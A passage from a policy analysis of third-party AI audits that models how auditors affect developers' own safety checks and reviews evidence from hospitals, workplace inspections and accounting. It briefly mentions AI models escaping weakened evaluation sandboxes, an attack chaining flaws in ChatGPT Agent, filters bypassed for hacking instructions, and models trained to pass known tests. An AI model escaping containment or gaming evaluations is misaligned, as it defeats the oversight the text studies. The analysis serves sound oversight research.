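Two kinds of yearly report would give supervisors and legislators some information about auditors. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Government Accountability Office's first report on the capacity and independence of IVOs would be due within a year of enactment. By then, the department might have licensed one IVO or none.

The bill does not require these reports to cover audit quality. Congress could ask how many repeat audits were done and how often they found serious flaws the first auditor missed. It could also ask for each IVO's share of the work and the number of IVOs that rely on the same subcontractor.

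In California, each designated IVO must report yearly to the agency and the legislature, starting no sooner than a year after its designation. The report must summarise the IVO's standards and methods, describe changes in its governance or funding that are relevant to its independence, and list any changes to the information in its application. The IVO may redact trade secrets and security details if it explains the kind of redaction and the reason for it.

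These reports would show whether an auditor had changed but not whether it was any good. An IVO could truthfully report the same methods and donors as last year while finding half as many flaws. The agency can improve on this without a new law, because it decides what goes into the application. If it asks applicants to list their clients, their subcontractors and the hours they spend on a typical audit, IVOs will have to report changes to those answers every year.

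### When there are too few auditors to strike one off

Suppose an inspection shows that an IVO has been hiding flaws, and the department wants to revoke its licence. If three IVOs share five developers, each has an average of 1.67 clients. Revoking the licence would leave the other two with an average of 2.5 each, or 50% more.

| IVOs sharing five developers | Average clients before | Average clients after one loses its licence | Increase |
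|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 | 5 | 100% |
| 3 | 1.67 | 2.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 1.25 | 25% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.56 | 11% |

The remaining two might have to do hurried audits, so revoking the licence could make audits worse for a while. Both the department and the IVO would know this. In the earlier invented figures, a harsh report costs an auditor $500,000 in expected business, while a lenient one has a 20 percent chance of exposure, which costs $5 million. If that $5 million comes entirely from losing the licence, the threat of revocation makes a lenient report the worse choice financially only if the auditor believes the department is more than 50 percent likely to revoke the licence after exposure.

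The bill would make officials even more reluctant to revoke a licence, because doing so could put an innocent client in breach of the law. A very large developer must retain a licensed IVO or risk a fine of up to $1 million a day, and the section that imposes this duty sets no grace period for a developer whose IVO has just lost its licence.

There are precedents for such reluctance. Andersen's collapse reduced the large accounting firms from five to four. In 2005 KPMG admitted helping clients evade taxes through illegal shelters, but prosecutors let it pay $456 million and avoid a conviction. The Justice Department explained that convicting an organisation can hurt innocent workers and even the national economy. In Europe, stricter rules after the PIP scandal left fewer notified bodies with more work to do. In 2023 the EU postponed its deadlines for recertifying many medical devices by several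 years, partly because those bodies could not finish in time.

More auditors would help most, as the table shows, but they take years to train. In the meantime, the department needs penalties it could actually use. It could make an IVO pay for a repeat audit, bar it from taking new clients, remove a lead assessor, or withdraw its permission for one field, such as biological risk, while letting it work in others. The FAA did something similar in 2019, when it took back from Boeing the job of issuing safety certificates for each new 737 MAX but left the company most of its other delegated work. It began to return part of that job in 2025.

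The threat of full revocation is also more credible if the auditor's competent staff can keep working. If 20 of its 30 assessors move to the other two IVOs, the field loses 10 people instead of 30, and the department can ban audit work by the managers who hid the flaws. Non-compete agreements would hinder these moves, although California already refuses to enforce most of them. Before it issues the first licence, the department could write a transfer plan that gives affected developers a 90-day grace period and assigns a government team to take over any urgent assessment.

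## How an outside audit can weaken or strengthen a developer's own checks

Removing lenient auditors makes the outside check more reliable, but it also reduces what a developer gains from finding its own flaws. The developer may then do fewer checks of its own because an auditor is checking too, an effect called *crowding out*. An audit can also have the opposite effect. *Assessing AI* (2025), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, argues that verification by a credible and reasonably disinterested outsider can motivate organisations to meet expectations. A small model helps show when each effect is likely to be stronger.

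### A model of the developer's choice

The model is an illustration with invented numbers. It follows one possible flaw in a new AI system, such as a way to get hacking instructions past a filter. Its letters have different meanings from those in the earlier formulas:

- *p* is the chance that the flaw exists.
- *e* is the chance that the developer's own checks find it, if it exists. Achieving *e* costs the developer *ke*²/2, so each extra percentage point costs more than the last.
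- *a* is the chance that the auditor finds a flaw the developer missed.
- *d* is what it costs the developer if the auditor catches the flaw, through a late fix, a delayed launch or embarrassment.
- *H* is what it costs the developer, on average, if the flaw escapes both of them, through lawsuits, fines and lost customers.

The developer's expected cost is

*C* = *ke*²/2 + *p*(1 − *e*)[(1 − *a*)*H* + *ad*]

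A slightly higher *e* adds *ke* to the cost of checking and saves *p*[(1 − *a*)*H* + *ad*] in expected trouble, per unit of *e*. The developer stops where the two are equal:

*e* = *p*[(1 − *a*)*H* + *ad*]/*k*

If the right side exceeds 1, the developer finds every problem. A better auditor catches more of the problems the developer misses, and each one caught costs the developer *d* instead of *H*. So as *a* rises, the developer checks less if *d* is smaller than *H* and more if *d* is larger.

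Suppose the flaw has a 50 percent chance of existing, *k* is $50 million, and the developer loses $60 million if the flaw escapes and $10 million if the auditor catches it. Then *pH*/*k* is 0.6 and *pd*/*k* is 0.1. Without an auditor, the developer spends $9 million on checks and finds 60 percent of flaws. It stops there because one more percentage point would cost about $300,000 and save about as much.

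If an auditor catches half of the flaws the developer misses, each missed flaw costs the developer $35 million on average instead of $60 million. Finding one more percent of flaws then saves the developer only $175,000, so it cuts its spending on checks to about $3 million and finds 35 percent of flaws. The table shows what happens to every 100 flaws under this and other assumptions.

| Situation | Developer finds | Auditor catches | Escape both |
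|---|---|---|---|
| No auditor | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Auditor catches half, and the developer checks as before | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Auditor catches half, and the developer adjusts | 35 | 32.5 | 32.5 |
| Auditor catches a tenth, and the developer knows it | 55 | 4.5 | 40.5 |
| Auditor catches a tenth, but the developer believes it is half | 35 | 6.5 | 58.5 |
| Auditor catches half, and a catch costs $80 million (*pd*/*k* = 0.8) | 70 | 15 | 15 |
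| Auditor catches half, but the audit halves the cost of an escape | 20 | 40 | 40 |

Without crowding out, the audit would cut escapes from 40 to 20. It cuts them only to 32.5, so crowding out cancels more than half of the benefit. The developer still gains, because its total expected cost falls from $21 million to about $14.4 million before the auditor's fee. The public may benefit less, because *H* leaves out any harm to other people that the developer doesn't have to pay for.

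A weak auditor can be slightly worse than none. With these numbers, escapes fall below 40 in 100 only if the auditor catches more than 20 percent of the remaining flaws. For serious misbehaviour, the catch rate could be 20 percent or lower. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that test results often reveal little about what a model will do outside the tested settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, said that such tests are becoming less accurate as AI systems grow more complex.

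### What official recognition adds

Official recognition can change a developer's behaviour even if the auditor's work stays the same. Suppose a good but unknown auditor catches 50 percent of the flaws that a developer's own checks miss, while the developer's managers guess that it catches 30 percent. The developer's checks catch 45 percent of all flaws, so 27.5 flaws in 100 escape both. The auditor then earns a licence, and the managers correctly raise their estimate to 50 percent. They cut back their own checks, which now catch only 35 percent of flaws, and the number that escape both rises to 32.5 in 100.

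Undeserved recognition does far more damage. If a licence leads managers to believe that an auditor catches half of the remaining flaws when it catches only a tenth, 58.5 flaws in 100 escape. If the managers knew the true rate, 40.5 would escape. The mistaken belief therefore accounts for 18 of the 18.5 escapes above 40, and the auditor's weakness for the other 0.5.

A developer's engineers would probably notice if an auditor ran outdated tests, since they know more about testing models than most auditors do. But the executives who set the safety budget may see only the auditor's credential and a short report, so they could misjudge the audit. Experience may not correct them, because a report with few findings is also what they would expect from a good auditor examining a safe model.

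A more informative credential would help managers judge how much checking is left to do after an audit. The disclaimer on California's register is accurate, but a manager can't tell from it what to expect of an auditor. An authority could test auditors with planted flaws and publish the scores. A manager would learn much more from knowing that an auditor found 12 of 20 planted flaws than from knowing that the auditor is licensed.

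Recognition can also change *H* and *d*. Customers and investors may forgive a developer more readily after an incident if a recognised auditor had passed the system, and some laws would give such a developer protection in court. If the cost of an escape falls by half, the developer finds only 20 flaws in 100. An auditor who catches half of the remaining 80 still lets 40 escape, so the audit does not reduce the number of escapes. But a recognised auditor may have to report to the government, and being caught then costs the developer more than it would if a private consultant sent a confidential memo.

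### Making it costly to be caught

In the table's best case, a flaw the auditor catches costs the developer $80 million, and one that escapes costs it $60 million. An escape can cost less than a catch because many escaped flaws never come to light. If one in ten leads to an incident that costs $600 million, the average escape costs $60 million. An auditor's finding that delays a launch by a month could easily cost more than that, and the cost is certain. In this case, the developer finds 70 of every 100 flaws, more than it would without an auditor, and only 15 escape.

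However, the developer now prefers an auditor who finds nothing. In the model, a better auditor lowers the developer's expected cost if *d* is below *H* and raises it if *d* is above. So an audit strengthens the developer's own checks only when the developer would rather not have the audit. Such a developer has a motive to hide flaws as well as find them, so the auditor's access matters more.

This is also an argument against relying on voluntary audits. With no other reason to hire an auditor, a developer in the model volunteers only if it loses less from being caught than from an escape, and in that case it also cuts its own checks. Real developers have other reasons, such as winning customers, so the argument doesn't apply to every voluntary audit. But compulsory audits can cover developers that would lose a lot from being caught, and voluntary schemes will tend to miss them.

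A regulator can raise *d* without a fine, for example by making the developer delay a release until the auditor has confirmed the fix. Penalties should apply mainly to flaws that the developer's own tests ought to have found. If an auditor needed a new method and three months of work to find a flaw, punishing the developer would mostly encourage it to hire less inventive auditors.

Some laboratory evidence supports making each checker's failures visible. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* describes an experiment in which people watched an automated system for failures, either alone or with a partner. Those who had a partner and expected no individual feedback found 25 percent fewer failures than people working alone, and the pairs together did no better than one person. When people with partners expected feedback on their own performance, they checked about as much as people working alone,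 and the pairs found more failures. An audit report that lists what the developer's own tests missed would provide similar feedback, especially if officials and the board read it.

### How far to trust the numbers

The results depend heavily on how quickly the cost of checking rises, which nobody has measured for AI developers. In the model, the cost of one more percentage point grows in proportion to *e*. If it grew with the cube of *e*, because the last flaws are very hard to find, a developer that started at 60 percent would cut its checks only to about 50 percent, and 25 flaws in 100 would escape, down from 40 before the audit. If it grew with the square root of *e*, the developer would cut its checks to about 20 percent, and almost 40 flaws would still escape.

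Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, reached a similar conclusion with a more general model, in which several people check the same system and all suffer if it fails. Each extra checker leads the others to make less effort. Adding a checker lowers the chance of failure only if a 1 percent cut in a checker's miss rate raises the marginal cost of checking by more than 1 percent. With the cost curve and numbers used here, one checker finds 60 percent of flaws and misses 40 in 100. Two checkers each make less effort and find only 37.5 percent, so together they still miss 39 in 100.

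The illustrative model holds the auditor's catch rate fixed, which may overstate how much auditors catch. Experiments on people who inspect the same material in turn suggest that the second checker is more likely to reduce their effort than the first. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, had people search images for rare targets in a task modelled on mammography. When the second inspector couldn't see the first one's marks, neither showed any sign of reduced effort. When the marks were visible, second inspectors spent significantly less time searching than first inspectors, although the pairs still found more than people working alone. In an earlier study that Cymek reviews, inspectors who assumed someone would check after them found as many defects as inspectors working alone.

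The developer usually checks first and the auditor second, so these experiments are mildly reassuring about whether audits crowd out the developer's own checks, but less reassuring about the audits themselves. They suggest that an auditor should run some tests before reading the developer's results. But the experiments measured how hard individuals searched during a laboratory session. They can't show how often a chief executive moves staff from testing to product work, which is a different problem from individuals making less effort.

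Another assumption is that the auditor is equally likely to catch any flaw the developer misses. The developer's tests probably find the easy flaws first, and an auditor who uses the same methods will catch few of the rest. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) gives an extreme case from engineering. In 1996 the Ariane 5 rocket broke apart after the same software fault shut down its guidance computer and an identical backup within milliseconds of each other.

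An auditor whose methods differ from the developer's catches more flaws and crowds out fewer of the developer's own checks. Suppose a certain flaw could be found only by a biologist with classified knowledge, who works for the auditor. The developer cannot save money by leaving that flaw to the auditor, because its own tests would not have found it. Crowding out is a threat mainly where the auditor's tests overlap with the developer's. Airlines that fly twin-engined aircraft across oceans must have different people maintain each engine, so that one mechanic's mistake cannot stop both. AI developers and auditors could likewise agree to use different tests and different staff.

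Some audits, which the Frontier Model Forum calls confirmatory assessments, examine the developer's checks rather than the AI model. The assessor looks at how the developer did its tests and whether the evidence supports the developer's conclusions. In the formal model, the auditor penalises missed flaws and cannot see *e* itself. A confirmatory assessor can see at least part of it, and would notice if a developer that ran 500 attempts per test last year ran 200 this year. This should protect checking that leaves records, such as planned tests. It gives less protection to informal checking that leaves few records, such as an engineer's habit of trying to break the filter on Friday afternoons.

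Finally, the model treats the developer as one person who minimises costs. Many people on safety teams took the job because they worry about AI, and they won't search less carefully because an auditor is coming. But their managers decide how many people are on the team and how much time they get. The model also assumes that the developer fixes every flaw it finds, but a finding reduces risk only if somebody acts on it. An auditor can help by checking that the developer has fixed the flaws it already knows about, which hardly competes with the search for new ones.

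### Sagan's warning about backups

The political scientist Scott Sagan gave the best-known account of how an extra safeguard can reduce safety. His *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) examines proposals, made after the September 2001 attacks, to add guards at American nuclear sites, and identifies three ways an added safeguard can backfire. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes his account of them at length.

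In the first, the extra part adds a way for everything to fail at once. Sagan's example is an aircraft on which 40 percent of engine failures, such as fires, also disable all the other engines. If each engine has a 1 percent chance of failing on a flight (far too high, but easy to calculate with), an aircraft with one engine loses all power on 1 percent of flights. A second engine lowers the figure to 0.8 percent, but a third raises it to 1.2 percent, which is worse than having only one.

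Auditors can also introduce this kind of risk. The faulty exercises behind the Claude break-ins came from an outside evaluation partner. Using more auditors improves a developer's chance of finding flaws, but each organisation that holds an unreleased model with weakened safeguards adds another sandbox from which the model could escape.

Sagan's second problem is *social shirking*, in which people do less because they believe others will take up the slack. It resembles crowding out, but people may do it without calculating anything. The size of the effect is disputed. In Sagan's example, one guard is 75 percent effective, and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that multiplying it by 0.85 each time was more plausible. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds.

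| Guards | Each addition subtracts 15 points | Each addition multiplies by 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% |

The two assumptions lead to very different estimates of the effect of adding a sixth guard, but similar estimates for a second. A developer and one auditor correspond to two guards, so adding the auditor helps even under Sagan's pessimistic numbers. The warning applies more to schemes with many layers, such as a developer with an internal review team, a yearly compliance auditor, an IVO and a government tester, where each can assume that another has looked.

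The third problem is *overcompensation*, in which people use a safety improvement as a reason to take more risk. Sagan applies this to the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded after launch in January 1986 because unusual cold had stiffened two rubber seals in a booster rocket, one a backup for the other. The night before the launch, four senior managers at Morton Thiokol, the booster's maker, dropped their support for postponing it when a NASA official reminded them of the backup. They did not consider that the cold could disable both seals. The backup is only one explanation for what happened. Others include pressure to launch on schedule and rules that had come to treat known problems as acceptable.

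The same conversation could happen before the release of an AI model. An engineer is worried about a test result, a manager points out that a licensed auditor will examine the model next week, and the engineer drops the objection. A developer might also treat the auditor's approval as a reason to give its agents wider permissions or to cut testing from six weeks to four. The mathematical model leaves out these effects because it keeps *p* and *H* the same with or without an audit.

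Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* simulates Sagan's three problems and suggests that some are more serious than others. In the simulation, infiltration by insiders, the security equivalent of an engine fire, made added guards counterproductive. Shirking wasted effort and made infiltration more damaging. Overcompensation did not backfire by itself, but it left the system more exposed to infiltration. These results follow from assumptions about guards, so they are weak evidence about AI. Still, they are a reason to worry at least as much about leaks and faulty sandboxes as about developers who shirk.

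### Stopping at the legal minimum

Once a law requires an audit, a developer may do no more than comply. Jefferson Public Radio reports that the Center for Democracy and Technology reached this conclusion in guidelines for policymakers in September. Matt O'Shaughnessy, who co-wrote the guidelines, said a legal requirement can "make it harder for assessors to get the buy-in they need" for deeper changes. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, as the guidelines are titled, gives the example of New York City's 2021 law on audits of hiring software, a law whose scope was apparently too narrow to change much of what employers do.

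A legal minimum leads a careful developer to cut back only if it also reduces what the developer gains from doing more. If a law required developers to find at least 45 percent of flaws, a developer that would have found 35 percent would have to improve, and one that already found 60 percent would have no new reason to change. But suppose customers and courts treat any developer that meets the standard as careful, so that an escape costs it $30 million instead of $60 million. In the model without an auditor, the developer that used to find 60 percent would then cut back to exactly 45 percent, the same level the law requires of the weaker developer.

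Meeting an audit's minimum requirements can also take time away from better work. If a safety team of 40 needs six people to collect documents for the auditor, it has 15 percent fewer people for testing. Managers may not notice the loss because the documents look like safety work. *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* (Bogen, 2025) warns that vague terms allow "checkbox compliance", which appears rigorous but ignores real risks.

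A further problem in AI is that developers write the frameworks that compliance auditors check them against. A developer that blocks 94 percent of hacking requests fails its audit if it promised 95 percent but passes if it promised 90. The easiest way to prepare for an audit may therefore be to promise less, and to replace "we will test each model for 20 days" with "we will test each model appropriately". An adequacy assessment reduces this temptation because the assessor can object to the promise itself. A legislature that requires only compliance audits should at least make developers publish and justify every change that weakens a framework.

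Supporters of audits expect legal requirements to improve developers' own checks. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that strong requirements can prevent performative testing, in which a company tests its model to reassure the public without wanting to find problems. In Fathom's *Congressional Briefing*, Conrad Stosz of Transluce says that companies respond very quickly to incentives and would probably achieve safety if somebody could clearly define it. He is probably right, but that means companies will also respond quickly to a poor definition. Nobody yet has a good definition of safety for frontier models, so a fixed minimum standard is riskier for them than in a field such as fire safety.

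### Safety staff and what auditors can teach them

An audit can also strengthen the position of employees who want more checking. A researcher who asks for two more weeks of tests is asking managers to accept a definite delay to avoid a harm that might not happen. If an auditor will read the test logs in March and report to the government, the researcher can say that the report will show the tests were skipped. Bunn makes a related point that guards are more likely to stand and fight if they think they can win. Safety staff likewise have more reason to pursue an unwelcome finding if they expect an outsider to back them.

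An auditor's approval can weaken the position of a developer's internal safety staff. A manager can ask why a junior researcher still objects after a licensed organisation has passed the model. The auditor's official credential makes that challenge more persuasive, even if the auditor spent two weeks on the system and the researcher has spent two years. To avoid this, auditors could interview the internal safety team before signing and report any unresolved disagreement. Internal staff would then benefit from the audit even if the auditor disagreed with them.

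Developers can also learn methods from auditors. After CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent, for example, OpenAI could just fix the two flaws, or it could also start testing whether other minor flaws combine into serious ones. Only the second response would improve its own checks. In the model, learning lowers *k*, the cost of finding flaws. If an auditor catches half of the remaining flaws, *k* would have to fall by about 42 percent, from $50 million to $29 million, for the developer to keep finding 60 percent of flaws. A smaller drop to $35 million would still help, because the developer would find 50 percent and 25 flaws in 100 would escape, instead of the 32.5 that would escape if *k* stayed at $50 million.

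A developer needs the auditor to explain how it found a flaw, because it can't learn from a certificate that says only "pass". But a developer that knows all of an auditor's tests can train its model to pass them without making it safer. The auditor could share the tests it has finished using and keep a new set private for the next audit, which is more work but still lets the developer improve.

Hiring could undo some of the benefit of outside audits, because audit firms short of specialists will recruit from developers' safety teams. A developer that loses five of its best testers has weaker checks, even if its managers never meant to rely on the auditor. Some of those testers will find more flaws as auditors because they can examine several companies. But the developer's staff work with its models every day during training, while an auditor may arrive two weeks before release.

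## Evidence from other industries on firms' own checks

In the model, an audit can strengthen or weaken a developer's own checks, but the model's numbers are invented. Most of the real evidence comes from studies of hospitals, factories and listed companies, which outsiders have inspected for decades. Researchers have also run experiments on people who share a checking task.

Most of these studies examined whether outside checks make an organisation safer, not whether it checks itself more. The answers can differ. In the model's main case, the audit reduced the number of escaped flaws even though the developer found far fewer itself, so a count of escaped flaws alone would have missed the drop in what the developer found.

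It therefore matters whether the researchers measured effort, disclosure or outcomes. *Effort* is how much checking people do, such as the seconds they spend on each image, and it is the only direct measure of an organisation's own checks. *Disclosure* is what an organisation tells others about its faults, which can improve because managers have become more honest rather than more thorough. *Outcomes* are final results, such as injuries or deaths, which can improve because an outsider found the fault.

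### How much people check when somebody else also checks

The most direct measurements of effort come from laboratories. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, people who had a partner and expected no individual feedback missed more failures than people working alone. They also cross-checked the automated system significantly less often, so bad luck does not explain the extra misses.

Those pairs worked at the same time. In Cymek's image searches, people checked in turn, which more closely matches a developer and its auditor. People who went first spent 8.9 seconds on each image when they knew a partner would see their marks, compared with 7.6 seconds for people working alone and 7.0 for people who went second.

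The increase from 7.6 to 8.9 seconds is the opposite of crowding out, but it narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07) and may be due to chance. There was no such increase when the marks stayed hidden, so if it is real, it is probably because people take more care when somebody will see their work. A developer whose auditor reads its test logs is in roughly the same position.

People who check second are more likely to slacken, especially if they are busy. Cymek describes an earlier experiment in which participants did three jobs at once, including quality control at a simulated chemical plant. Those who received the ratings of a highly reliable partner checked substantially less themselves. They did not put the saved effort into the job that was theirs alone, so they did less work overall, whereas a manager who moves staff from testing to other work gets something in return.

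Official recognition gives an auditor a title, and another experiment that Cymek reviews comes close to testing the effect of a title. Participants looked for cracks and other defects in ultrasound images of a copper part after somebody else had inspected them. The researchers told some participants that this colleague was highly experienced and told others only that it was another person. The colleague had found only 66 percent of the defects, and participants could discover this poor performance for themselves. The two groups found about the same number of defects, apparently because the colleague's performance mattered more to them than the researchers' description.

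People adjust their own checking to a colleague's actual record. In a document-checking experiment, participants who followed a highly reliable checker spent less time and missed more errors, but those who followed a less reliable one did not. A developer's engineers can judge an auditor by what it misses, so a licence may not influence them much. An executive who sees only the licence cannot judge the auditor this way, and none of the experiments covers that situation.

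The laboratory results are also about individuals rather than firms. Most of Cymek's participants were students, and each received €20 for about an hour. They could decide how carefully to look at the next image, but they had no safety budget or product launch to make decisions about.

### Companies without an outside opinion on their controls

American law allows a comparison between listed companies that must have their own checks audited and those that are exempt. Managers of listed companies must report whether their *internal controls* work, meaning the procedures that keep the accounts accurate, such as requiring two people to approve a large payment. Section 404(b) of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act also requires an independent auditor to examine those controls and give an opinion. In July 2010 Congress permanently exempted companies with less than $75 million of publicly held shares from this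 audit, according to *Internal Controls* (2013), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO.

The arrangement resembles a confirmatory assessment of an AI developer, because in both the company checks its own controls and an outsider then judges the result. If the outside opinion crowded out companies' own checks, exempt companies should be better than others at finding their own weaknesses, since no auditor will find them later.

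In *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, Ge, Koester and McVay (2017) estimated that exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees from 2007 to 2014, by comparing the rise in fees since 2003 at exempt and non-exempt companies (freewritings.law, 2018). They also estimated that operating performance was $719 million lower at companies that misreported their internal controls and did not fix them. Failure to disclose weak controls also delayed a $935 million fall in the companies' market value.

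The two costs should not be added together. Unrepaired controls made the companies perform worse, which is a real loss, while a delayed fall in the share price mostly moves money from people who bought shares before the fall to the people who sold to them. Even so, the $719 million loss from worse performance is by itself almost twice the saving in fees.

Managers who expected no auditor may have misreported because they looked less carefully for weaknesses. Or they may have known about the weaknesses and kept quiet, in which case their reporting was dishonest but their checks still worked. Ge and colleagues measured disclosure and its consequences, so their study cannot distinguish between these explanations. They also had to estimate the amount of misreporting, because counts of reported weaknesses leave out companies that hide them. The finding is still evidence against the simplest version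 of crowding out, in which a company takes over the work as soon as the outsider leaves.

Spending on internal testing would be a better measure of effort, but it is hard to observe. In another review, GAO found that companies subject to the audit requirement generally spend more in total on complying with the Act than exempt ones. This could mean that an outside opinion makes companies do more themselves. But the companies subject to the requirement are also larger, and they cannot easily separate the cost of testing controls from other costs, such as software they also use for other purposes.

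Even a clear fall in spending would be ambiguous. According to the CLS Blue Sky Blog, supporters of the requirement expected costs to fall as companies moved from setting up controls to maintaining them. A company that spent 20 percent less on its own checks in the fifth year might be relying on its auditor, or might have learned to do the same checks for less.

### Hospitals in the week of an inspection

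The Joint Commission, the largest accreditor of American hospitals, inspects them without warning every 18 to 36 months. Michael Barnett, Anupam Jena and colleagues at Harvard compared Medicare patients admitted in the week of an inspection with those admitted to the same hospitals in the three weeks before and after. The data covered 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012. Miller reports in *Under Scrutiny* that patients admitted during an inspection were 1.5 percent less likely to die within 30 days, and those at major teaching hospitals were nearly 6 percent less likely.

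About 7 in 100 patients died within 30 days in ordinary weeks, so the overall difference is roughly one death per 1,000 patients. Given the margin of error, the true difference could be close to zero. The result is still useful because hospitals did not know when the inspectors would come, so they had little chance to postpone difficult cases. They also had the same accreditor before, during and after the visit, so their official status cannot explain the difference.

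The inspectors did not treat patients, so the improvement probably came from the staff. But it did not come from the things inspectors watch most closely. Pressure ulcers did not become less common during visits, and neither did infections caught in hospital, which better hand-washing might have reduced. The researchers think staff were generally more alert because they knew somebody was observing them, but did not measure alertness.

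The reduction in deaths disappeared soon after the inspectors left. A hospital inspected for one week every two years spends about 1 percent of its time under inspection, so even a large reduction would prevent few deaths if it lasted only that long. The result supports the view that outside checks can raise effort, but it is not evidence that they change an organisation's habits.

### Workplaces chosen by lottery

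Inspections of factories and warehouses seem to have longer-lasting effects, although researchers disagree about how large the effects are. Safety inspectors usually go where injuries are common, so simply comparing inspected workplaces with others would make inspections look harmful even if they worked. Researchers avoid this problem by studying workplaces that inspectors chose partly by chance.

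*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that California had randomly selected for inspection with 409 similar ones that it had not. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has also used a lottery to choose which dangerous workplaces to inspect. Arnold Ventures funded research on 13,251 of these workplaces and has published a summary of the main result. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) later analysed the federal lottery again.

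Two other studies used the injury rate above which OSHA put workplaces on its priority list. Workplaces just above that cutoff should be much like those just below it. *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety* (Li and Singleton, 2017) compared workplaces on either side over several years. Consultants made a similar comparison for the US Department of Labor's *Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration’s Site-Specific Targeting Program*, using 7,045 worksites and injury rates from two years before and after 2008.

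| Source | Comparison | Change in injuries after an inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Levine and colleagues | Random selection in California, with matched workplaces | 9.4% fewer |
| Arnold Ventures | Federal lottery, analysis planned in advance | 4% fewer serious injuries, not statistically significant |
| Johnson and colleagues | The same lottery, followed for five years | 9% fewer serious injuries |
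| Li and Singleton | Just above and just below the federal cutoff | About 20% fewer |
| US Department of Labor | Federal cutoff, around 2008 only | Small, not statistically significant |

The two estimates from the federal lottery differ partly because the lottery did not fully determine which workplaces were inspected. Only about 80 percent of the chosen workplaces were inspected, and so were 24 percent of the others within the next three years. The chosen group as a whole had 3 percent fewer serious injuries. Dividing that by the 56-percentage-point gap in inspection rates gives a crude estimate of 5 percent fewer serious injuries per inspection. The longer period and a different statistical method presumably account for the rest of the gap between 4 and 9 percent.

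The estimates based on the cutoff conflict more sharply. Li and Singleton's 20 percent estimate comes from workplaces near the cutoff, mostly in manufacturing, and may not hold elsewhere. When they used only the 2007 data that the consultants had relied on, they too found little effect. They also note that most earlier research found that inspections had little or no effect on safety.

The California result is less certain than one from a fully randomized comparison. Levine and colleagues did not know which workplaces had been in the draw but not selected for inspection, so they had to choose similar workplaces for comparison themselves. The US Department of Labor's *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, a review with the same title as the original study, rates the evidence as moderate for this reason. The margin of error is also wide,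 from 2 to 18 percent fewer injuries.

Taken together, the results make a modest reduction in injuries likely, perhaps between 4 and 10 percent. However, the federal injury figures come from employers' own records, and an employer that fears another visit might record fewer injuries without preventing any. The California figures are less vulnerable to this problem because they come from compensation claims, which are harder for an employer to hide.

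An inspector is at a workplace only briefly, so if fewer people are hurt there two years later, the employer must have changed something, though it may not have started checking for hazards more. For example, if an inspector orders a missing guard for a saw, the guard prevents injuries for years even if the employer never looks for another hazard. Michael Toffel, who worked on the California and federal research, told the Daily Herald that the team wanted more data "to see exactly how inspections reduce injuries".

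The benefit also depends on where inspectors go. Johnson and colleagues estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing the workplaces where an inspection would help most. Choosing those with the highest expected number of injuries would have worked nearly as well. A supervisor of AI auditors could follow a similar rule and direct extra checks at developers with many recent incidents. But a developer that reports its incidents honestly would then face more inspections, so some checks should stay random.

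### Do certificates make organisations careful?

Comparisons of certified and uncertified organisations have the opposite bias from comparisons of inspected and uninspected ones, because careful organisations are more likely to seek certificates. Suppose 50 careful factories have 4 injuries a year per 100 workers and 50 careless ones have 8. Forty of the careful factories and ten of the careless ones obtain a safety certificate, which changes nothing about how they work. The certified factories then average 4.8 injuries and the others 7.2, so the certificate appears to prevent a third of injuries.

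This *selection problem* affects nearly all comparisons of certified and uncertified organisations. One solution is to follow the same organisations over time and compare them with others that started out alike. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) did this for OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing workplace safety, in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* They combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with government data on injuries at American workplaces.

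They found that workplaces that sought the certificate already had fewer cases of injury and illness than comparable ones. After certification, cases fell by a further 20 percent relative to similar uncertified workplaces, and cases serious enough for the employer to move a worker to another job or restrict their duties fell by 24 percent.

*OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014) also found that safety improved at 211 listed American manufacturers after certification. The gains were larger at companies with complex operations whose parts depended closely on each other. This is mildly encouraging for AI, since a developer's models, monitors and internal agents also interact in complicated ways.

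Some doubt remains about timing, because a company may apply for a certificate in the same year that it appoints a stricter safety manager, who may be the actual cause of the improvement. Certification also requires the company to set up new procedures, admit outside auditors and display the certificate. The 20 percent estimate covers all of these changes together, so it does not isolate the effect of the certificate itself. The new procedures probably account for a large part of it, and they are a form of the company's own checks. An AI law that required developers to set up such procedures might gain much of the benefit even if the auditor added little.

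### Accredited hospitals compared with state-inspected ones

Evidence from American hospitals comes closer to isolating the effect of the accredited title. To treat Medicare patients, a hospital needs either accreditation from an approved private body or an inspection by a state agency. About three quarters pay a private accreditor. Both groups have inspectors on site, but they differ in who inspects them and in the title they can display.

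*Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 state-inspected ones, using data on more than 4.2 million admissions of patients aged 65 or over.

| Measure | Accredited | State-inspected |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, 15 medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, six types of surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
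| Readmissions within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

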